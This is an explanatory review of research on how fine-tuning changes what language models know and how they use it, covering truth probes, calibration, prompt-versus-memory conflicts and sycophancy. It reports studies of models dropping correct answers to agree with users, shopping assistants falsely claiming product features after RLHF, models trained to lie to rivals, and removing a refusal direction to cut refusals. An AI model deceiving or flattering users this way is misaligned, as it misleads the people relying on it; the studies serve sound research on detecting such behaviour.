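A fine-tuned model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia may have lost the correct fact during fine-tuning, or it may still have the fact but have learned to answer differently. The answer alone doesn't show which happened, so researchers examine the model's internal activity, alter it to see whether the output changes, or compare the model's confidence with its accuracy. The results suggest that fine-tuning leaves most stored facts in place and mainly changes how a model uses them. It is less clear whether a model knows every fact that researchers can extract from it.

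### Probes and causal tracing

At each layer, a language model represents every token by a list of several thousand numbers, its hidden state. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of the text from a hidden state. To build one for truth, researchers run the model on statements they know to be true or false and record the hidden states h. A common method then subtracts one average from the other:

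t = mean of h(true statements) − mean of h(false statements).

The result, t, is a direction in the space of hidden states. For a new statement, the probe outputs σ(h · t), where σ is the logistic function that also turns reward scores into probabilities. A high value means the probe classifies the statement as true.

Causal tracing tests whether the model uses the information in a hidden state. Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced it in 2022 to find where a model stores a fact, and they edited facts through targeted changes to the weights. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, adapted the method to compare base models with tuned ones. They asked each model whether a statement was true and ran it three times:

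1. They gave it a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and recorded the hidden states.
2. They gave it a false statement that differed only in the subject, such as "The city of Seattle is in France".
3. They gave it the false statement again, but replaced one hidden state with the matching one from the true statement.

If the answer changes from "FALSE" to "TRUE", the replaced state carried the relevant knowledge. The team measured the effect as log[P(TRUE) / P(FALSE)] and repeated the third run for every layer and token to map where the model stores the fact.

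### What tuning preserves

Du and colleagues made these maps for the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, for versions with SFT alone, and for the developers' final versions. The maps hardly changed with tuning. Replacements mattered mainly at the subject, the object and the last token, and the correlation between base and tuned maps was between 0.97 and almost 1 in every case except the Mistral SFT model on negated statements about Spanish words. That model already called most of the false ones true, so the method had nothing to detect. The correlations were just as high for facts taken from the SFT data.

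Part of this similarity comes from the team setting every score in the lower half of the range to zero before comparing the maps. This hides changes at less important locations. The maps also average over many simple statements, so they don't rule out the damage to individual facts that Kaplan and colleagues found after SFT.

The team also moved hidden states between models. States from a base model almost always worked in its tuned version, but states from the tuned version often failed in the base model. Tuning seems to keep the old representations of facts and add new ones. Du and colleagues suggest that a developer could correct a fact in a base model and transfer the correction to the tuned one, although their experiments replaced hidden states rather than editing weights.

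The direction that marks truth also carried over. The researchers trained probes on five sets of statements and tested them on a sixth. On the final Llama model, a probe from the base model classified 95.9% of statements about cities correctly, compared with 94.7% for a probe from the final model itself. Across all the sets and both model families, the base model's probe was never more than 2.3 points worse than the tuned model's own. The researchers left out the Mistral SFT model, whose hidden states gave only chance results. On the base model's hidden states, the same cities probe reached 81.1%, so tuning may have made the difference between true and false statements clearer.

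Adding or subtracting t in the hidden states could also change whether the model labeled a statement true or false. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible shift, the final Llama model's answers shifted by 0.66 to 0.90 with the base model's direction and by 0.62 to 0.88 with its own.

The team calculated a refusal direction in the same way, from harmful and harmless requests, but the results were different. The final Llama model refused 98% of harmful requests. Removing its own refusal direction from the hidden states cut this to 1%, removing the SFT model's direction cut it to 36%, and removing the base model's direction cut it only to 95%. Adding the base model's direction made the SFT model refuse 85% of harmless requests, so there was some overlap, but it made the final model refuse only 8%. A base model thus already separates true statements from false ones, while much of what makes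 a model refuse requests develops during tuning.

### A different direction for giving way

Du and colleagues tested statements that researchers had supplied, but a model's own false answers may look different internally. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) collected answers in which a model gave way to a user by asking it science and mathematics questions, then asking again with an invented biography of an expert who preferred some answer. They counted a switch to the expert's answer as a sycophantic lie.

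The probes were scored by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true example above a random false one, where guessing gives 0.5. On Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on one kind of truth, such as definitions or facts about fictional worlds, worked well on the others but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies. A probe trained on all the kinds together, including the lies, did well on everything, so the information was available, but along a different direction from the one found by training on ordinary facts.

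Tuning appears to widen this separation. In the base versions of the 70-billion-weight and 8-billion-weight Llama models, probes trained on other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies. In the tuned versions, they scored 0.62 and 0.59, respectively. A probe that marks "The capital of Australia is Sydney" as false in a neutral text could therefore miss the same sentence when a tuned model writes it to agree with a user. Larger models may have more unified directions. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that the direction for affirmative statements and the general direction become more consistent as models grow more capable.

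### Confidence before and after tuning

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% probability. To measure the mismatch, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 80% confidence and gets 70 right, and gives another 100 with 60% confidence and gets 55 right. Its error is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.075.

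OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made the effect of tuning on calibration widely known. The base model was highly calibrated on a subset of the MMLU exam, but the tuned model was much less so. Measured by its average score across a set of exams, the model's knowledge hardly changed, from 73.7% before RLHF to 74.0% after. But RLHF greatly improved GPT-4's score on TruthfulQA, which suggests that it changed which of several stored answers the model gave. However, OpenAI had not checked whether the tuning data contained TruthfulQA questions.

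Later open models show the same pattern. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested the base and tuned versions of six models on MMLU, using the usual chat format for the tuned versions.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | ECE, base | ECE, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.07 | 0.17 |
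| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Most of the harm came from the tuning and a smaller part from the chat format. Asking the models to state their confidence in words or percentages did not remove the harm. On MMLU-Pro, a harder exam, *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports that Gemma 3 27B's calibration error rose from 0.04 to 0.48 while its accuracy fell from 49.4% to 47.8%. A model would get such an error score if it were almost certain of every answer and right about half the time.

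A model can become overconfident without losing any knowledge. Reinforcement learning concentrates probability on the answers that earn the most reward, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which reward models often scored confident answers higher whether or not they were correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) also attributes overconfidence to developers optimising for accuracy and rarely measuring calibration.

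An early experiment supports the view that the information survives. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) describes a model that looked badly calibrated after RLHF. Raising its temperature to 2.5, which means dividing its raw scores by 2.5 before converting them into probabilities, largely fixed the calibration on several tasks. With two possible answers, this changes a probability of 95% to 76%. The order of the answers stays the same, so the adjustment can't restore a forgotten fact. The researchers warn that more intensive training might do damage that adjusting the temperature can't repair.

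Newer methods for restoring calibration also draw on what tuning left intact. *BaseCal* (2026) uses signals from the base model to recover calibrated confidence from hidden states. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) gave Qwen 3 4B, whose original training ended with reinforcement learning, a further round of SFT on tasks that included judging its own answers. This restored its calibration, but reinforcement learning and DPO on the same data did not.

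It remains unclear what inside the network causes the overconfidence. Du and colleagues examined entropy neurons, which adjust a model's confidence without changing the order of its answers. Base and tuned models had largely the same ones, so these neurons can't explain the change. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that part of the overconfidence depends on who appears to have given the answer. When they presented an answer as the model's own instead of the user's, average confidence in it rose by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on how they measured it, even though the answer and the stored facts were the same. They therefore recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking the model how likely it is to be right.

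### When a probe and an answer disagree

Probes often identify the right answer when the model gives a wrong one, and some early studies compared this with lying. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined these disagreements in two early base models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. On science exam questions from SciQ, GPT-J preferred the right answer 84.1% of the time, and a probe identified it 88.6% of the time. The gap was tiny on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions (61.8% and 62.5%), and large on CREAK, a set of true and false claims (50.4% and 71.0%).

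Most disagreements could be explained without supposing that the model knew the right answer and gave a wrong one. Often the model was confidently wrong while the probe was unsure, so the probe did better because it was better calibrated. In other cases, the model and the probe were each better on different questions. Averaging their probabilities raised GPT-J's accuracy on SciQ to 90.5%, which would not have happened if the probe had contained everything the model knew. Cases in which the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong were common only on CREAK, where probes also made many errors. GPT-J did no better than chance on that dataset, and the researchers suspected that a better prompt would have changed this result.

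The probes also had an advantage in the comparison because they had learned from labelled examples, while the models answered without any. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on such examples, it scored 6.9 points higher than the probe on SciQ and 4.0 higher on CREAK, but 1.7 lower on BoolQ.

Recent studies have found larger gaps between what a model encodes and what it answers. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024) gives the example of models that name Seattle as the capital of Washington state but also give the correct answer, Olympia, a high probability. On questions from the database DBpedia, Llama 3 8B ranked the right answer first 17.2% of the time and among its top five 57.9% of the time. Counting a top-five answer as knowledge is generous, because a model that knows only the names of a state's largest cities would often have the capital among its top five.

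The ranking test in *Inside-Out* is stricter. In one example, Gekhman and colleagues asked Gemma 2 9B who makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. When asked to check candidate answers, it rated "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" equally likely to be correct. The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first, but with a probability of only 46.5%, and it might have learned that manufacturers often share a name with their products.

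Extracting this knowledge helps only a little in practice. Across three models, choosing whichever of 1,000 sampled answers the probe scored highest raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among those sampled.

The studies above examined models at a single stage of training, whereas *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) compared models before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. The models acted as shopping assistants. When the prompt stated that the cheapest product lacked a feature the customer wanted, Llama 3 8B claimed the product had it in 11.8% of cases before RLHF and 67.9% after. When the prompt didn't state whether the product had the feature, the rate of such claims rose from 20.9% to 84.5%.

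To compare the model's claims with its beliefs, the researchers also asked it the question in multiple-choice form and recorded the probability p it gave to the feature being present. Their index of indifference to truth is 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between p and whether the model claims the feature. RLHF raised this index by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model became less committed to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it. The results are consistent with that conclusion, but the facts came from the prompt, not the weights. Also, p is an output of a tuned model, so poor calibration may distort it.

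### Does a readable fact count as a known one?

Researchers disagree about how much a model must do to count as knowing a fact. Gekhman and colleagues count a fact as known even if only a probe can rank the answers correctly, while Calderon and colleagues distinguish storing a fact from recalling it. A stricter definition would also require the model to know related facts. Gekhman and colleagues note that a model may not really know that Paris is the capital of France unless it also knows that Paris is in France, but they do not test for such related knowledge.

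Lenient definitions of knowledge depend on the probe, which may have learned the facts from its own training labels. Gekhman and colleagues guarded against this by training their probe on separate questions and making sure the training set contained no information about the test facts. They also trained it mostly on questions the model could answer, so that it would learn to detect knowledge the model already had. Du and colleagues likewise tested their probes on subjects absent from the training sets.

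A probe could also respond to what people commonly say instead of what is true. This can be checked by training a probe only to separate likely text from unlikely text, as *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) does, and then testing it on true and false statements. If it separates those too, a supposed truth probe may be measuring likelihood. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports evidence against the simplest version of this objection. A probe that picked out falsehoods people once believed had a direction almost unrelated to that of the truth probe. The paper still accepts that its truth probe may track coherence or likelihood rather than belief.

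*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) finds that when a false answer comes from a strong association in the training data, the model's hidden states resemble those of a model recalling a fact. If a model names Sydney as Australia's capital because so many texts mention the two together, a probe may detect the strength of that association and score the answer as true.

The choice of examples used to train a probe can reverse its result. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, trained Gemma 2 9B to report a secret value of 0 or 1 truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true value and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be tracking either. Such a probe had an AUROC of 0.006 in conversations with rivals, which could look as if the model had hidden the truth. A probe trained on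 both kinds of conversation scored 1.000, but it had about twice as many training examples, and it may have detected a copy of the input because the prompt stated the value.

Jayabahu also found that training a new probe for each condition can create differences that a single fixed probe doesn't show. With one prompt, a new probe scored 0.080 and a fixed one 0.986 on the same conversations. This result supports the comparison by Du and colleagues, who applied the base model's probe unchanged to tuned models. If Ying and colleagues trained separate probes for their base and tuned models, their comparison is weaker, because part of the drop on sycophantic lies could come from the probes.

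A probe that tracks truth may still find information the model never uses. Ying and colleagues made the model more confident in correct answers by pushing hidden states along directions specific to one kind of truth, but pushing along the general truth direction made it slightly worse. Du and colleagues could flip the model's verdicts with their direction, but only in a task that explicitly asked whether a statement was true. The model may not use the same information when it answers an ordinary question.

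The same doubts apply to using probes as lie detectors. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested four detectors on 31 open models that had been told to lie, and all four worked better on more capable models. On 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs, the detectors based on internal activity or output probabilities did much worse. Only a language model that read the written reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 82%, partly because Cooney had used that same reasoning to verify the beliefs.

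## Which wins when the prompt contradicts stored knowledge?

Either the prompt or stored knowledge can win, depending on how the prompt states the contradiction, the instructions it contains, and how well the model knows the fact. Fluent false passages often override stored knowledge, even in large models. Tuning makes some models better at resisting a single false sentence and others worse.

To test this, researchers ask a model questions without any supporting text and keep the ones it answers correctly. They then ask those questions again with a false answer in the prompt and count how often the model gives that false answer. The test resembles retrieval-augmented generation, a common design in which a program searches for documents and adds them to the prompt before the model answers.

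Some studies don't first check whether the model knows the fact, so a model that doesn't know it can seem to be deferring to the prompt. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, found that GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models could not name the author of any book in their test, even with no false statement in the prompt. When such a model repeats a false author, it has no stored answer for the prompt to override.

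Two early results seemed to conflict. In 2021, Shayne Longpre and colleagues replaced the right answer in a passage with a wrong one, and models ignored the altered passage about 47% of the time. In 2024, Jian Xie and colleagues used fluent passages written to support a wrong answer, and models accepted them about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, cites both figures and attributes the gap to coherence, because a passage with a swapped name still contains other details that fit the original answer. But the studies also used different models, so a fair test has to give the same model the same falsehood in both forms.

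### A false sentence and a false passage

In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on the base and tuned versions of three small models. They used 764 false statements for Llama and Qwen and 870 for Gemma. Most were about which sport an athlete plays, and others were about official languages, company headquarters and capitals. The short form was a single sentence, such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball." The prompt then repeated the sentence without its last word. The long form described Messi as a professional basketball player drafted into the NBA. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

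| Model | One sentence, base | One sentence, tuned | Passage, base | Passage, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100% | 87.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

Tuning more than halved how often models followed one-sentence falsehoods, but it did little to stop them from following false passages. Some of the improvement came from answers that named neither sport, which Gemma never gave before tuning and gave 48 times afterwards.

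The passages may have influenced the models partly through repetition, since they stated the false answer three to five times. When Fouilhé and colleagues stated a false capital twice instead of once, Pythia models of every size preferred it to the true one in 85 to 97% of cases. Pandere and colleagues also don't report checking that each model knew each fact. This probably matters little when comparing a base model with its tuned version, since both should have stored mostly the same facts, but it makes the percentages harder to interpret.

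### Memory heads and context heads

Each layer of these networks contains several attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to the place where the model is about to write. In 2024, Zhuoran Jin and colleagues identified heads in the later layers that mainly promote the stored answer (memory heads) and others that mainly promote the answer in the prompt (context heads). Many heads do some of both, so Pandere and colleagues gave each one a score:

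S = (c − m) / (|c| + |m|).

Here c is how strongly the head pushes toward the prompt's answer and m is how strongly it pushes toward the stored answer. A pure context head scores 1 and a pure memory head scores −1.

The team then estimated how much a small change in each head's output would shift the model between the two answers. For the one-sentence falsehoods, eight or nine of the ten most influential heads were the same before and after tuning. Only two or three heads in each model family changed role.

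To check that these heads affect the answer, the researchers disabled the five strongest context heads by replacing each head's output with its average, a form of ablation. This reduced the rate at which the base models followed the false sentence by 31 percentage points for Llama, 41 for Qwen and 83 for Gemma. In the tuned models, which already followed it less often, the rate fell by 10, 12 and 34 points. Disabling the five strongest memory heads raised the rate by 4 to 25 points. Disabling five random heads from the same part of the network barely changed it on average.

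Pandere and colleagues conclude that tuning reweights existing heads rather than building a new mechanism. This fits Du and colleagues' finding that tuning leaves most representations of facts in place. The evidence is strong that the same heads matter, but weaker that reweighting them caused the change in behaviour. The average score S moved by less than 0.05 in every family. In Qwen it moved very slightly toward the prompt, even though the tuned model followed the prompt 43 points less often. The connections between heads also changed more than the heads did. Of the 50 most important connections, the base and tuned models shared 38 in Llama, 35 in Gemma and 28 in Qwen.

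A head's role may also depend on the prompt. Fouilhé and colleagues cite 2025 work by Gaotang Li and colleagues in which memory and context heads switched roles after slight changes to the conflict. Pandere and colleagues' models had only 3 to 4 billion weights, so tuning may not work the same way in much larger ones.

### Why the effect of tuning varies

Fouilhé and colleagues tested 31 models with up to 32 billion weights on one-sentence falsehoods from the same collection. Tuning made the Ministral 3 Instruct models give the stored answer 20.9 percentage points more often, on average. But it made Qwen 3 models give it 12.7 points less often, and it made the versions of Ministral 3 tuned for reasoning give it 5.0 points less often. Tuning therefore does not consistently shift models toward stored knowledge.

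The wording of the question can matter even more. After a false statement about a country's capital, the tuned Qwen 3 14B gave the stored answer 0% of the time when the prompt asked a question such as "What is the capital of Poland?" The rate was 71% when the prompt ended with an unfinished sentence, as in Pandere and colleagues' test, and 95% when that sentence began with "Of course". The model had the same knowledge each time, so no single figure describes how much it relies on the prompt.

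Some models may copy a word from the prompt without evaluating the false claim. When Fouilhé and colleagues changed statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" to "The capital of Poland is not London", the smallest Pythia model still preferred the named city in 97% of cases, probably because it was just copying a nearby word. For the largest Pythia model, the same change cut the rate from 51% to 9%.

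Neither study used the chat template, the fixed format that marks the user's and the assistant's turns in a deployed assistant. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* that tuned models become worse at using information in the prompt when this template is applied. Tests without it may therefore not reflect how a tuned model behaves in practice.

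The amount and content of SFT also matter. Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, tracked Llama 2 7B during SFT on a general collection of demonstrations. The share of false contexts it followed rose from about 30% to 60%, then fell to around 35%, while its scores on standard tests kept improving. On one of the tests, the share peaked well before the first pass through the data ended.

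They explain this with two kinds of demonstration. In one, the prompt states that someone called Emmy loved playing the violin and asks which instrument she played; in the other, the person is Einstein. The model can answer the question about Emmy only from the prompt, so it starts with a high loss on it, and early training mainly teaches it to read the prompt. After that, the Einstein examples make up more of the remaining loss, which the model can reduce further by using what it already knows. Training only on demonstrations that included a context also made the model follow the prompt less, so the decline did not depend on questions that test memory alone.

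Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, found that training can also make models rely more on the prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen 3 models on exam questions in subjects such as law and health, with eight documents in each prompt. When more of these documents were about the right subject, the models later did better with documents that supported the correct answer, but they did worse with no documents and were more easily misled by documents that supported a wrong answer. Lee, Yoon and colleagues, in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, likewise found that models trained with supporting text depended less on stored knowledge.

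These results are compatible if SFT strengthens whichever source makes the training answer easier to predict. That source may be memory for a question about Einstein's violin, and is probably the document for a hard law question. Differences in training data could explain why tuning shifts model families in different directions, although these studies did not test this directly.

### Large models

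Jeripity Venkata tested five larger models on 450 questions, mainly about films, books and other creative works. When a single false sentence came before the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. Pandere and colleagues' tuned models followed such sentences 22 to 37% of the time, but those models were completing a sentence, not answering a question in a chat.

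Ignorance explains only part of this. Without the false sentence, the models had answered just 40 to 62% of the questions correctly. But when they were also reminded of their earlier answers, GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence on 98.2% of the questions it had originally answered correctly, and Claude did so on 93.2%.

The models switched to the false answer less often when their own answer appeared as an earlier turn in the conversation and the user then mentioned a source that disagreed. The first two columns below show how often they switched in this set-up. The last column comes from a separate test on 100 of the questions, in which the prompt included an instruction to use the model's own knowledge because the document might contain errors.

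| Model | Obscure subjects | Well-known subjects | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |

When told to use only the document, all five models followed it practically every time. Gemini almost always switched to the document's answer by default, but rarely did so when told to rely on its own knowledge. A high rate of following the document therefore doesn't mean that a model is unable to keep its own answer.

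Jeripity Venkata distinguishes three situations. If the prompt contains only a contradicting text, the quality of that text matters most. If the model's own answer is also in the conversation, the strength of its knowledge matters most. If the prompt says which source to use, that instruction dominates. The evidence is strongest for the third. For the first, the study did not vary the quality of the text, although the contrast between sentences and passages in the smaller models supports the claim. The boundary between the first two is less clear, because in 17 of Fouilhé and colleagues' 31 models, a lone false sentence had less effect on answers about better-known countries.

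In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) asked each model questions about news events to check what it knew before showing it any text. They had Gemini 3 Flash write a true and a false passage for each question. In the first prompt, they warned the model that the passage might be incorrect and told it to give the answer it believed. On events from before the models' training data ended, GPT-5.1 still gave the false answer 42.7% of the time, and o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, did so 33.9% of the time. Three other models did so about 80% of the time.

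A second prompt told the models to check whether the passage was trustworthy, then either answer from it or abstain. GPT-5.1 and o4-mini gave the false answer more often with this prompt, 74.8% and 87.0% of the time. The increases were largest on questions the models had answered correctly without a passage, at 37 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and 60 for o4-mini. When the passage was true, GPT-5.1's accuracy also fell, from 92.3% to 62.5%, almost entirely because it abstained more.

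In one case, the question was which caucus the American politicians Greene and Gosar had tried to form in 2021. With the first prompt, o4-mini gave the right answer both when the passage was true and when it was false. With the second prompt, it accepted a false passage about a "Freedom First Caucus" but abstained when a true passage named the America First Caucus. Checking a passage for coherence can't detect a well-written falsehood, and the second prompt gave the model little opportunity to use what it knew.

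A third prompt warned of misleading passages and told the model to put its own knowledge first. It restored 546 of the 552 correct answers that GPT-5.1 had replaced with falsehoods under the second prompt. Accuracy with true passages stayed within one point of its level under the first prompt. But the third prompt helped much less with questions about events after the training data ended, where the models knew at most 10% of the answers. On one set of these questions, o4-mini still gave the false answer 75.2% of the time, compared with 82.3% under the first prompt. Lai and Huang used one answer per question to decide what a model knew, which is a weaker test of belief than consistent answers to several versions of the question.

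### When the prompt should win

A model is often right to follow the prompt. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of Argentina's men's football team, who were world champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. A model trained before that final should accept a reliable report of the result. It should also follow a company's price list that was never in its training data. But *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) points out that a search can also return a forum joke or a satirical article, and argues that any fixed rule about whether to trust the prompt or stored knowledge does worse than weighing both.

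A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that for a certain kind of question, the stored answer is right with probability m and the page is right with probability p, and that their errors are independent. If the two disagree and one of them is right, the odds that it is the stored answer are

m(1 − p) : p(1 − m).

Suppose a page in the prompt is right 90% of the time and contradicts the model's stored answer. For capital cities, where the stored answer might be right 99% of the time, memory is 11 times as likely to be right as the page. For the current football champions, where the stored answer might be right only 30% of the time, the page is 21 times as likely to be right. Always trusting the prompt would usually give the wrong capital, and always trusting memory would usually give the wrong champions, so neither rule amounts to truthfulness.

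Models don't seem to make this distinction well. A model should usually be easier to persuade about facts that change over time, but *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models were harder to persuade about facts that change over time or are disputed. It also reports that these two properties predicted persuasion better than a fact's popularity did.

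The right behaviour also depends on whether the user is asking about the world or about the text. A summary that silently corrects an article's mistake misrepresents what the article says, even though the correction is true.

Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, measured this kind of error with 940 pairs of documents that differed only in their central claim. One document in each pair contradicted what models typically believe, and the other agreed with it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported the claim faithfully for 66.7% of the contradicting documents, 32 percentage points lower than for the agreeing ones. For Tulu 3 70B, an open model, the gap was 4 points after SFT and 31 after DPO. On safety-related subjects such as health misinformation, the share of Tulu's summaries that reversed the claim without saying so rose from 6.2% to 46.9%.

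The researchers counted a summary as faithful if it reported the claim and then added a clearly separate disclaimer, so that the user learns both what the document claims and that the claim is wrong. Instructions to be faithful can discourage these disclaimers. Gemma 3 12B stopped adding them when prompted to add no knowledge or opinion of its own, so its faithfulness on socially sensitive subjects fell by 26 points.

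The team also changed the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B along a single direction, which raised faithfulness from 76% to 93% on a small set of safety-related documents. This extends the internal evidence to a larger model, but the test involved summarising rather than answering factual questions.

### Training a model to choose its source

Training rewards copying the prompt if every passage is true, and ignoring it if every passage is false. Developers therefore need to include both true and false passages and reward the correct answer, whether it comes from the prompt or from stored knowledge. The examples must also contain clues to which source is right, such as the date of a page or the kind of fact. *Parameters vs. Context* (2026) describes training with passages that may be correct, wrong, self-contradictory or irrelevant. Training only on false passages that the model should follow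 is less useful. Goyal and colleagues found that it made models follow the prompt more often, but only on tasks similar to those in training.

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, tested whether rewarding success can teach a model to weigh earlier knowledge against new evidence. They trained tiny language models on text games in which a key normally opens a chest 80% of the time. In a small share v of games, the key never works and the player needs a hammer. After k failures with the key, the probability that this is such a game is

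v / (v + (1 − v) × 0.2ᵏ).

With v at 5%, this is 21% after one failure and 57% after two. The best choice is to try the key again after the first failure and switch to the hammer after the second. Before reinforcement learning, the models chose the hammer 22% and 56% of the time, close to these probabilities. Afterwards, they chose it 10% and 77% of the time. The same reward made them rely more on earlier knowledge when the evidence was weak and less when it was strong.

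This worked only if the models already tried the hammer often enough. When the hammer appeared in at most one in 232 of the relevant decisions in the original training data, none of 90 runs learned to switch, and the models used the hammer less than before. The algorithm was a version of GRPO, which learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. A run had about an even chance of success when the expected number of groups with at least one winning hammer attempt was 35. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned to switch even when the hammer appeared in only one in 232 of those decisions.

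The same problem could arise when a factual question comes with a fluent false passage, if the model almost never gives its stored answer. Adding a warning about misleading passages to some training prompts might make that answer more common, since a similar warning restored nearly all of GPT-5.1's lost answers.

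## Why do models drop correct answers to agree with users?

Base models already give some weight to claims in the prompt, including a user's mistaken ones. Later training adds a separate habit of dropping an answer when the user objects. Models can pick up this habit from supervised fine-tuning alone, although many researchers have blamed RLHF for sycophancy. Preference training (RLHF or DPO) then strengthens the habit in some models and weakens it in others.

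Sycophancy has three main forms. A model may adopt a false claim that the user includes with a question. It may answer correctly and then back down when the user asks "Are you sure?" Or it may praise the user's work or approve of the user's conduct more than either deserves. The first two can show a model going against what it knows, because researchers can check whether it answers correctly without the user's claim or challenge. The third often has no right answer to check against.

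*Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identifies five ways of measuring sycophancy, so rates from different tests are not interchangeable. Behaviour that looks the same may also have different causes inside the network. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) compared three proposed modes of sycophancy in 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier that read only the text told the modes apart with 57.8% accuracy, but the model's internal activity separated them perfectly from layer 14 onward.

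### The first tests

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic tested language models for sycophancy on matters of opinion. Each prompt contained a short biography of the user, including their views on politics, philosophy or language research, and asked the model to choose between two positions. They found, according to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), that large pretrained models already tended to take the user's side, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. The 2026 paper also cites a 2023 rerun of the language-research questions that found little or no sycophancy in OpenAI's base models.

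A model can agree with an opinion without contradicting anything it knows, so Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, added tests with right answers. They tested five assistants: Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B.

In one test, the user responded to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest rice producer in 2020, then apologised and changed its answer to India. In another test, the user suggested a wrong answer but added "I'm really not sure". This reduced accuracy by up to 27%, with Llama 2 affected most and GPT-4 least. When the user asked for an analysis of a famous poem but named the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the error, although they could identify the poet when asked. They also gave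 more positive feedback on arguments, poems and mathematical solutions when the user claimed to like the text or to have written it.

### What raters and reward models favoured

All five assistants had learned from human feedback, which made the raters an obvious suspect. Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's data on helpfulness and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then predicted the raters' choices with a logistic regression:

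P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃).

Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if B does and 0 if they are equal. Each α measures how much raters favour that feature when the other features are equal. The regression predicted 71.3% of new choices correctly, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion weights trained on the same data.

Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors of which answer raters preferred, though not always the strongest. Raters also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, but even a change from 50% to 56% corresponds to a reward lead of 0.24. At a β of 0.1, the ideal policy would multiply the odds of an answer with that lead by about 11. The regression can't prove that agreement itself caused the raters' choices, because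 agreeing answers may differ in ways that the 23 features don't measure.

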